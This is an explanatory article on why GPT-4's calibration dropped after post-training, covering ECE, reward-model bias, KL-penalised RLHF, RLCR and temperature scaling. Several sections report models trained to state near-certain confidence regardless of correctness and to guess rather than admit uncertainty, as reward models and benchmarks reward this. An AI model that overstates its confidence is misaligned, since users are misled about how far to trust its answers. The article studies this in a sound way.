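# How RLHF reduced GPT-4's calibration: the 2023 finding and what it shows

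## What OpenAI measured in GPT-4 and what it left out

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, on 14 March 2023. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two small plots that compare the model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Before that training, the probabilities the model gave to answers on a multiple-choice test matched how often those answers were right, but afterwards they matched much less closely. People who write about AI safety have cited the plots ever since, usually as evidence about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method in that training. How much the plots can support depends on exactly what OpenAI measured, which the company described only in two sentences, a figure and its caption.

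Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is the pre-trained model, or base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-4*, that the base model needs prompt engineering "to even know that it should answer the questions".

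Post-training is everything that comes after pre-training. OpenAI described its version in the system card, a safety document published with the technical report. The model first learned to imitate good responses written by human trainers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Trainers then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trained GPT-4 to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. This is the basic RLHF process. A GPT-4 classifier also supplied extra reward for refusing the right requests, and OpenAI trained the reward model on additional comparison data meant to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods.

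### Calibration and how to measure it

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days when she gives a 20% chance, and so on for every probability she uses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) credits this strict definition to a 1982 paper by Dawid.

Two numbers could count as a language model's forecast. The GPT-4 plots use the answer probability, which is the probability the model assigns to an answer's tokens. A developer can read it from the output distribution, and its logarithm is called the logprob. The other number is stated confidence, the figure or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The two can differ. Laird, a forecasting blogger who was puzzled by the plots, gave the example of asking a chatbot how likely it is that a human will set foot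 on Mars by 2030. The chatbot might reply "90%", which is a forecast about Mars, while the model's probability for that reply is 80%, which is only the chance that the chatbot will write "90%".

To draw a calibration plot, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's confidence. Perfect calibration puts every bin on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the plot into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in which each bin counts in proportion to its size:

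ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are right, and confₘ is their mean confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The absolute value removes the direction of the error. If the model had given the first 100 answers at 0.5 confidence, ECE would also be 0.10, but from underconfidence.

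Calibration is different from both accuracy and discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The model in the example gets 130 of 200 answers right, or 65%. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.65, its accuracy would be the same and its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is about 0.55 in the original example and would be 0.5, which is chance, if every answer had a confidence of 0.65. If every 0.9 in the original were changed to 0.7, ECE would drop to zero but AUROC would stay at 0.55, because the order of the answers would be the same. So a model can lose calibration and keep its ranking intact, and ECE alone isn't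 enough to tell whether that has happened.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

Pre-training penalises a model by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take a case with two possible continuations, where the first has true probability p and the model gives it q. The expected loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

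and its derivative, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. With p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 costs 0.61 on average (in natural logarithms), a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.76, and a forecast of 0.99 costs 1.39. Exaggeration loses because the occasional miss is so expensive. The same holds with any number of continuations.

Real models never reach the exact minimum of the loss, but Kalai and colleagues give an argument that requires less than that. They multiply the probabilities of all responses above some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals, up to sign, the gap between the total probability the model gives those responses and their share of the training distribution. If there is a gap, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model was not yet at a minimum. The argument assumes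 that the model is flexible enough to approximate this rescaling. It also covers only a single threshold, and having no gap there is a weaker condition than having a low ECE.

None of this guarantees calibrated answers to exam questions. Log loss rewards the right probability for the next token in a text, and texts contain wrong answers. OpenAI described GPT-4's training data as including "correct and incorrect solutions to math problems". After an exam question and the word "Answer:", a base model should give each letter the probability that it comes next in such documents. Predicting that letter is the same as predicting the correct answer only if the documents nearly always give the right one.

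Training loss is averaged over all the text, and four-option questions on professional law are a tiny share of it, so a model could be overconfident about law and underconfident about chemistry with almost no increase in overall loss. Kalai and colleagues list prompts that differ substantially from the training data as a familiar source of errors. The argument from log loss also does not apply to stated confidence. Log loss pushes a base model to write "90%" about as often as people write it in that context, and those people are not always right nine times in ten.

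It takes an experiment to find out whether a base model is calibrated on an exam. Anthropic ran such experiments on its own models in 2022, and OpenAI later did the same for GPT-4.

### The two plots

The finding appears in the report's fifth section, on limitations. OpenAI admitted there that GPT-4 "can also be confidently wrong in its predictions". It then wrote that the pre-trained model is "highly calibrated", and that "after the post-training process, the calibration is reduced".

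Both panels of the figure use the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The horizontal axis, P(answer), groups answer options into bins by the logprob the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. The vertical axis, P(correct), shows the accuracy within each bin, and a dotted diagonal marks perfect calibration. The left panel, "Calibration curve (model=pre-train)", shows an ECE of 0.007, so probability and accuracy differed on average by less than one percentage point. The right panel, "Calibration curve (model=ppo)", shows an ECE of 0.074, about ten times as large. In the caption, OpenAI writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

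An average gap of seven points is larger than it may sound because of how OpenAI counted. According to the caption, it binned all four options, not only the model's top choice. Most entries are therefore wrong options with small probabilities, which usually have small gaps and bring the average down. A model that put all its probability on one letter and was right on a share a of the questions would show the effect. Its chosen letters would have confidence 1 and accuracy a, a gap of 1 − a. The other three letters would have confidence 0 and accuracy (1 − a)/3, a gap of (1 − a)/3. Since the chosen letters are a quarter of the entries, the ECE would be (1 − a)/2. The base model scored 86.4% on MMLU as a whole, and at that accuracy complete certainty would produce an ECE of 0.068.

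OpenAI's 0.074 is close to that, which suggests that it is a large value on this scale. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI gave no accuracy for the subset, and it does not prove that the post-trained model was close to certain of everything.

Later accounts often overstate what OpenAI wrote. In the caption and its sentences about calibration, OpenAI attributes the loss to "post-training" and does not mention RLHF. Only the right panel's title, which includes "PPO", links that plot to reinforcement learning. When Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reprinted the figure in 2025, they described it as GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. That fairly describes the timing, but a hasty reader could think it means reinforcement learning caused the change. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote of "our current post-training process", which leaves open the possibility that a different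 process would have reduced calibration less.

OpenAI also did not call the post-trained model overconfident, although readers may infer this because the remark about being confidently wrong comes directly before the calibration result. The term would need qualification anyway. If the four answer probabilities for each question sum to one, they average 0.25, and exactly one option in four is right, so average confidence equals average accuracy whatever the model does. A miscalibrated model's probabilities must therefore be too high in some bins and too low in others.

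### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training method and data, citing competition and safety. It also did not give the size of the MMLU subset used for the calibration result or explain how it chose the questions, so outsiders cannot put error bars on either ECE.

OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it used for the calibration plots. It reported using five worked examples in the prompt for the headline MMLU score and three for the translated versions of the test, but it did not say how many it used for the plots, or whether the post-trained model saw the questions in a chat format. These details could matter a good deal, because an assistant that has learned to reply in full sentences may give little probability to a bare letter. The plot would then depend on whether OpenAI rescaled the four letters' probabilities to sum to one.

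A more serious gap in the evidence against RLHF is the lack of a calibration plot for the model after SFT and before PPO. The two panels show the model before and after the whole sequence, in which it was trained to imitate the trainers' examples and then trained by reinforcement learning with both the reward model and the refusal classifier. Any of these, or several together, could have reduced calibration. Researchers later separated the effects in experiments on other models by measuring calibration after each stage.

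OpenAI also did not report a test of stated confidence alongside the plots, so the figure is not evidence of how sure GPT-4 sounds. If anything, according to the system card, the model "still displays a tendency to hedge in its responses". Others have since tested the confidence that assistants state. The blog post *Are language models good at making predictions* compared GPT-4's forecasts with the outcomes of prediction-market questions, and found that events to which GPT-4 gave a 20% chance happened around 35–40% of the time. Scale, an AI data company, prompts models for a confidence score with every answer on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. OpenAI's later model o3 got 20.3% of them right, with an average stated confidence of 55%. Both results show poor calibration, but neither test includes a base model, so they cannot show that post-training made stated confidence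 worse.

### What RLHF did to accuracy in the same report

Elsewhere in the GPT-4 report, the effects of RLHF look good or neutral. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers, such as common sayings and misconceptions. After RLHF, it did far better. In the system card, OpenAI put accuracy at around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version, and attributed the improvement to its work on hallucinations. OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could be due to contamination.

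RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score. In an appendix, OpenAI compared the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on some individual exams changed much more, in both directions. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The microeconomics exam has only 30 multiple-choice questions, so the fall amounts to four questions and is probably noise.

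 In the announcement, OpenAI was blunter and wrote that RLHF "does not improve exam performance (without active effort, it actually degrades it)".

The steady exam average makes it unlikely that post-training harmed calibration by erasing what the model had learned. But in the exam runs the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, whereas the calibration plots use the probabilities it assigned to the letters. OpenAI did not report whether accuracy on the MMLU subset also held steady. If it did, post-training changed the probabilities of the four letters far more than it changed how often the most probable one was right.

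## The reading that RLHF teaches models to sound surer than they should be

In March 2023, readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, commented on GPT-4's calibration plots in the thread on the model's release. One called the drop in calibration "a bad sign for alignment in general", since any reasonable safety method should preserve or improve calibration. Another guessed that RLHF is "unwittingly training the model to lie". A third pointed out that RLHF selects for answers that seem helpful to a rater, whether or not they are.

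A later exchange on the forum made the argument more carefully. It was about whether RLHF had already solved "behavioural safety", meaning roughly that a chatbot no longer does anything obviously bad. One side cited hallucinations as evidence that it hadn't. A commenter on the other side replied that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and that a confused system will make mistakes even under the best policy. But the same commenter counted miscalibration against RLHF, "because calibration is obviously good and the base model was capable of it". Ignorance can't explain why a model got worse at something it could do before post-training.

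The plots support the claim that a useful property, calibration, got worse. But this reading also claims that training rewards unwarranted confidence, which needs evidence from other sources.

### Mode collapse and a mistaken attribution

When people in the March thread expressed surprise, one commenter replied that the effect was not new and linked to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. The post compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time, often with a probability above 99% on the next token, while the base model's answers varied widely.

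The post's test with random numbers comes close to a calibration test, because the right probabilities are known. If a model is asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, each number should get about 1%. The base model's distribution was fairly flat, with slightly more probability on 42. The instruction-following model put between 10% and 70% on its most likely number, usually 97, 33 or 42. It was also biased when the prompt described the number as the roll of a fair die. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

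The title originally ended with "due to RLHF". janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, changed the title and apologised for spreading the error. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, which is a form of SFT. A reply titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and that some RLHF models had more varied outputs than base models.

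janus still thinks that RLHF can cause mode collapse too, and cites a summarisation model that OpenAI had deliberately over-trained against a reward model. It wrote its summaries to a single template, complete with recurring typos. Even so, the best-known example came from supervised training, so mode collapse is poor evidence that reinforcement learning in particular causes overconfidence.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

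Developers fit a reward model to pairs of preferred and rejected responses by adjusting its scores R to reduce

loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If raters tend to prefer responses that sound sure, the reward model will learn to score sureness, and PPO will train the assistant to supply it.

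Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models have this preference. They took preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and appended a made-up score to each response. Two of the tests compared a response with itself, once with a score from 7 to 10 and once with a score from 0 to 3. The rest of the text was identical, so a consistent preference could only be for the number. The main test covered a reward model built for PPO and a model trained with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs and can double as a reward model. Both consistently favoured the high score, for rejected and preferred responses alike. When the rejected response had the high score and the preferred response the low one, the models picked the rejected response far more often than they did without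 scores.

They ran these tests to explain a pattern they had already found in assistants' responses. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models trained with SFT but not RLHF gave a range of confidence scores, while the PPO and DPO versions of the same models gave mostly high ones. Because the comparison starts from SFT models, it doesn't measure any effect SFT had on the base model.

Higher confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO left models worse calibrated than SFT did, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257 because accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, while the model's expressed confidence rose only slightly.

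A control run in the same paper is better evidence for the mechanism. In the ordinary PPO run, no prompt asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had little chance to affect training. The control run used the same reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts asked for a score. After the control run, when Llama3-8B answered GSM8K questions without reasoning first, its accuracy was 10.5%, its ECE 0.895 and its AUROC exactly 0.5. Accuracy and ECE add up to 1, as they would if the model rated every answer ten out of ten.

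The researchers tried two corrections. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to favour a high score on preferred responses and a low score on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r̂ is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response one point better than average gains another point if s = 1 and loses one if s = 0. For a response one point worse than average it is the other way round. Neither method needs to know the right answer, because quality as judged by the reward model stands in for correctness.

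These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, answering directly:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, same reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Both corrections cut ECE with almost no loss of accuracy, and scores on two chat benchmarks stayed about the same. But AUROC was no better than under ordinary PPO. The corrected rewards made the model less confident overall without making its confidence much better at identifying wrong answers. They also did little where the model was nearly always wrong. On GSM8K without reasoning, ECE was still 0.80 under PPO-C.

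### Marking that rewards a guess

Benchmarks also reward guessing, according to Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about someone's birthday. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this kind of marking. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric may still rank that answer below a passable one that contains hallucinations.

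Their remedy is a penalty for errors. Choose a threshold t, subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and keep "I don't know" at zero. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point and the 30% guess is worth −0.4. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points and the guess is worth −1.8. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues would also state the threshold in each question, so that a single model could do well at every threshold by answering only when it is sure enough.

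The argument explains why a model would guess when it could abstain, but it is less useful for explaining how confident the model says it is. Right-or-wrong marking gives an answer the same score whether the model labels it "99% sure" or "30% sure", so it doesn't push stated confidence up, but it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately. The link to RLHF is also indirect, because RLHF rewards what raters prefer, and benchmark scores affect training only through developers' choices. The argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each answer and the mark is the reward.

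### Changing the reward

If the fault lies in what training rewards, then reinforcement learning with a better reward should produce honest confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method they call RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

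p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

and its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is zero only at q = p. Take the 30% guess again. Stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, stating 0% earns nothing, and stating 90% loses 0.27.

Honest confidence would be of little use if the model could get a higher reward by giving bad answers and stating low confidence in them. With q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. This depends on the scoring rule. With log loss instead of squared error, an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would get a reward of 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, with a stated confidence of 50%, would get an expected reward of −0.19.

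The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
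|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model apparently gave near-certain confidence every time, since its accuracy and ECE add up to 1 and its AUROC is at chance, as with the Llama model in the control run. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's because it got many more questions right. RLVR raised ECE only on the datasets it had not trained on. RLCR nearly matched RLVR's accuracy on HotpotQA and had by far the lowest ECE of the three on both sets. In a separate run on maths problems, ECE was 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR.

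Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model scored 0.09 without that reasoning. Damani and colleagues also found that the RLVR model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, while its stated confidence was at chance. So the model still had some information about which answers were wrong that its stated confidence did not reflect. On the maths problems, the answer probabilities were barely better than chance, at 0.52.

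RLCR is good evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general. It is less useful for RLHF as developers practise it, because the reward requires a known right answer and much of what people ask an assistant has none. The model also still had a high ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

In later work, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) refine the training target by asking the model for its confidence twice. In *CALIBER*, they train the confidence it gives before reasoning against its success rate over many attempts at the question, and the confidence it gives after answering against whether that answer was right. On a set of maths problems, their 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5% lower than that of the best method that asks only once.

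### How well current models state their confidence

Recent models still need such methods. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per maths question from three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, and their confidence scores clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

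This habit also limits what RLCR can do. When Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. A model learns by reinforcement only from what it writes, so one that almost never writes "30%" is almost never rewarded for it. In their analysis, the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses that value. The trained model therefore moved between a few high values until its average confidence was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Adding a round of SFT before reinforcement learning, with examples spread evenly across the whole range of confidence, improved both ECE and AUROC across five reinforcement learning methods. Damani and colleagues saw AUROC rise without this step, possibly because they started from a base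 model rather than a finished reasoning model, but neither paper tests this explanation.

Scale's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam is the longest public record of calibration for the largest commercial models. Scale squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. By this measure, OpenAI's o1 had an error of 83% in early 2025 and its successor o3 had 34%. But Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, got 36% when they replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers. The lower error reflected more evenly spread scores, which were still not tied to whether o3's answers were right. On GSM8K, o3 was even underconfident, stating 84% confidence on average when it was right 96.7% of the time.

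By 18 February 2026, according to Scale figures in an encyclopedia entry on *Humanity's Last Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46% at 34.4% accuracy, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had an error of 49% at 31.6%. A model with Gemini's accuracy that always claimed complete certainty would have an error of about 54%, so Gemini's stated confidence was close to useless on this test. For Claude and GPT-5 Pro, the equivalent figures are about 66% and 68%, which are further above their actual errors. Newer models have since replaced all three, and on 17 September 2026 Scale Labs announced a corrected version of the test that replaces some easy questions with harder ones.

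These errors probably overstate how badly the models would do on ordinary questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page explains that the organisers accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets some answers wrong when it is 90% confident, and a test made up of those questions would make it look overconfident. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may share many of the older models' mistakes. The leaderboard also ranks models by accuracy and reports calibration next to it, so developers who want to rank higher have an incentive to build models that guess, as Kalai and colleagues describe.

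### What the GPT-4 plots measured instead

There is good evidence that some reward models favour stated confidence for its own sake, and that training on such a reward can leave a model claiming certainty about everything. But all of this evidence is about what models write, whereas OpenAI's plots show the probabilities of the letters A to D. A bare letter has no confidence score or assured tone for a reward model to favour, and the test has no "I don't know" option that a guess could displace.

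The confidence a model states in words is easy to confuse with the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. One commenter in the March thread assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 how likely its answer was to be right, and took the second plot to show exaggeration aimed at winning reward. But a biased reward model could teach GPT-4 to write "95% sure" without changing the letter probabilities, and those probabilities could go to extremes even in a model that writes honest estimates when asked. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the thread that extreme probabilities are roughly what one should expect, because a model trained to give the best answer will put nearly all its probability on one letter even when it is unsure.

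## The reading that the model now picks answers instead of reporting probabilities

Christiano's example was a question on which the model assigns an 80% probability to answer A and 20% to answer B. A user would want it to say "A" every time, or better still "probably A", and few users would want "A" in 80% of conversations and "B" in the rest. Always saying A is right 80% of the time, but saying A and B in proportion to their probabilities is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

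A pre-trained model answers in proportion to its confidence because it is trained to predict text. Christiano wrote that, with a suitable prompt, its answer probabilities are its beliefs about the answer, or at least about the answer that would appear on the internet. After RLHF, the probabilities describe what the model will say to get a high rating. A quiz contestant who is 80% sure of an answer writes it down with probability 1, which doesn't make her overconfident. On this reading, OpenAI's second plot compares accuracy with probabilities that no longer measure how likely each answer is to be correct.

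John Schulman, who led post-training at OpenAI, drew a similar contrast in Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said that a base model is trained to predict text, while an assistant is trained to produce outputs that people will like and find useful.

One commenter in the thread still found it curious that RLHF does not act as a proper scoring rule on factual questions. A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster maximises by giving her true probabilities. Under such a rule, the model would say "A" with the same probability that A is right. The 80/20 case shows why it doesn't. If the model says A with probability q, its expected accuracy is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest at q = 1, whereas expected log loss is lowest at q = 0.8.

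Christiano agreed that RLHF probably isn't a proper scoring rule, even when a user asks the model to quantify its uncertainty, because the learned reward makes poor quantitative trade-offs. But he thought this was irrelevant to the calibration plot, where the model only has to pick an answer.

The objection does not refute his explanation, but it shows that the change has a drawback, which is avoidable on multiple-choice questions. When a calibrated model gives its most probable letter a probability of 0.8, a developer can choose that letter, be right 80% of the time and still use the 0.8 to judge how far to trust the answer. However, a reward model scores only the finished response, not the probabilities behind it. RLCR addresses this by making the model write its confidence into the response.

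### How RLHF sharpens the probabilities

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that if training maximises reward alone, the optimal model produces only the response with the highest reward, as Christiano expected. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Answer probabilities can therefore become extreme without the reward model's bias toward confident wording.

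RLHF normally includes a penalty that limits the collapse. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. If the reference model gives response i probability qᵢ, the new model gives it pᵢ, and its reward is rᵢ, training maximises

Σ pᵢrᵢ − b Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where b is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must sum to one, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to every pᵢ has to equal the same constant. That derivative is rᵢ − b log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − b, and solving for pᵢ gives

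pᵢ = qᵢ × exp(rᵢ/b) / Z

where Z rescales the total to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

A calibrated base model might give options A to D of a question probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model can't distinguish this question from others with the same probabilities, its average reward is 0.60 for choosing A, 0.20 for B, and 0.10 for C or D. With b = 0.2, the factors are exp(3) ≈ 20.1 for A, exp(1) ≈ 2.7 for B and exp(0.5) ≈ 1.6 for C and D. Multiplying the original probabilities by these factors and rescaling gives about 0.93, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01.

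A is still the most probable letter and is still right on 60% of such questions, but the model now gives it a probability of 0.93. It gives 0.04 to the option that is right 20% of the time and 0.01 to each of the two that are right 10% of the time. The model therefore overestimates A and underestimates the other three options. The average gap between probability and accuracy over the four options is 0.17, close to the 0.20 that complete certainty in A would produce.

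Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as new evidence. But in the example, the reward adds no information about the answer beyond what is already in the base model. Treating 0.93 as a belief about which option is right therefore means counting the same evidence twice.

How far the probabilities move depends on b. At b = 2 the probability of A rises only to 0.65, and at b = 0.05 it passes 0.999. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also describes how a very strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference, while a very weak one concentrates it on the highest-reward responses that the reference supports. OpenAI has not published the value of b for GPT-4, so 0.2 is only an illustration. The reference is usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions,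 not the base model, so the qᵢ would already include any miscalibration from SFT.

### Undoing the change with a temperature

If RLHF only sharpened the probabilities, flattening them should restore calibration. Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 2.5, the example's 0.93, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.61, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.11, and the average gap falls from 0.17 to 0.01.

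A single temperature recovers the base probabilities closely but not exactly. It would recover them exactly only if the reward were a linear function of their logarithms. Here, restoring the original ratio of A to B requires a temperature of 2.8, and restoring the ratio of B to C requires 1.7.

Anthropic had tried this on real models the year before GPT-4's release. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They listed the options with letters, ended the prompt with "Answer:" and read off the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, BIG-Bench's many multiple-choice tasks, and even TruthfulQA. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included worked examples.

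These results depended heavily on the format. The model had to see the options before choosing, because otherwise the probability of a single answer would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A base model that is well calibrated on a standard exam can therefore lose much of that calibration after a small change to the questions.

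They then ran what they called "a quick experiment" on assistants that Anthropic had trained from these base models with RLHF. The assistants looked very badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem across all three evaluations they tried. They also noted a consistent earlier Anthropic result, in which RLHF models had gender-bias scores very similar to those of a base model run at a lower temperature.

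This is the best early evidence for Christiano's reading. Temperature adds no information about the questions and never changes the order of the options, so the information needed for calibrated answers must have survived RLHF in these models. Using one temperature throughout also matters, because a separate temperature for each test could have hidden differences between them. But a calibration curve averages over many questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix. OpenAI published no test of whether changing the temperature would restore GPT-4's calibration.

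### Distortions that no temperature can undo

The worked example assumed that reward follows correctness. Suppose instead that option B is a popular misconception, and raters like it enough to add 0.6 to its reward. If nothing else changes, the probabilities after training are about 0.52, 0.47, 0.01 and 0.01. The base model gave A three times the probability of B, but now the two are almost equal. A temperature low enough to restore that ratio would leave C and D with almost no probability. A temperature of about 6 would restore the two-to-one ratio of B to C, but A and B would then both be at about 0.33. With a slightly larger bonus, B would become more probable than A, and the model's most likely answer would be wrong at every temperature.

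Rewards of this kind are plausible. Mitchell (2023) argued in a Stanford guest lecture, *Towards More Truthful LLMs*, that human labels only weakly encourage truth, because people find it much harder to judge whether a response is accurate than whether they like it. GPT-4's large gain on TruthfulQA suggests that its post-training discouraged popular misconceptions overall, but an average gain doesn't rule out distortions on particular questions.

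Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe a messier collapse than the one Christiano had in mind. A model trained on pairs of responses tends to favour the preferred one by more than the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of raters choose one response, for example, the model may give it 95% of the pair's combined probability. The researchers argue that the same effect carries over to exams, where the model settles on one letter "regardless of the correctness of their chosen option". Adjusting the temperature can reduce the resulting overconfidence, but it can't return the base model's most probable letter to first place if another letter now ranks above it.

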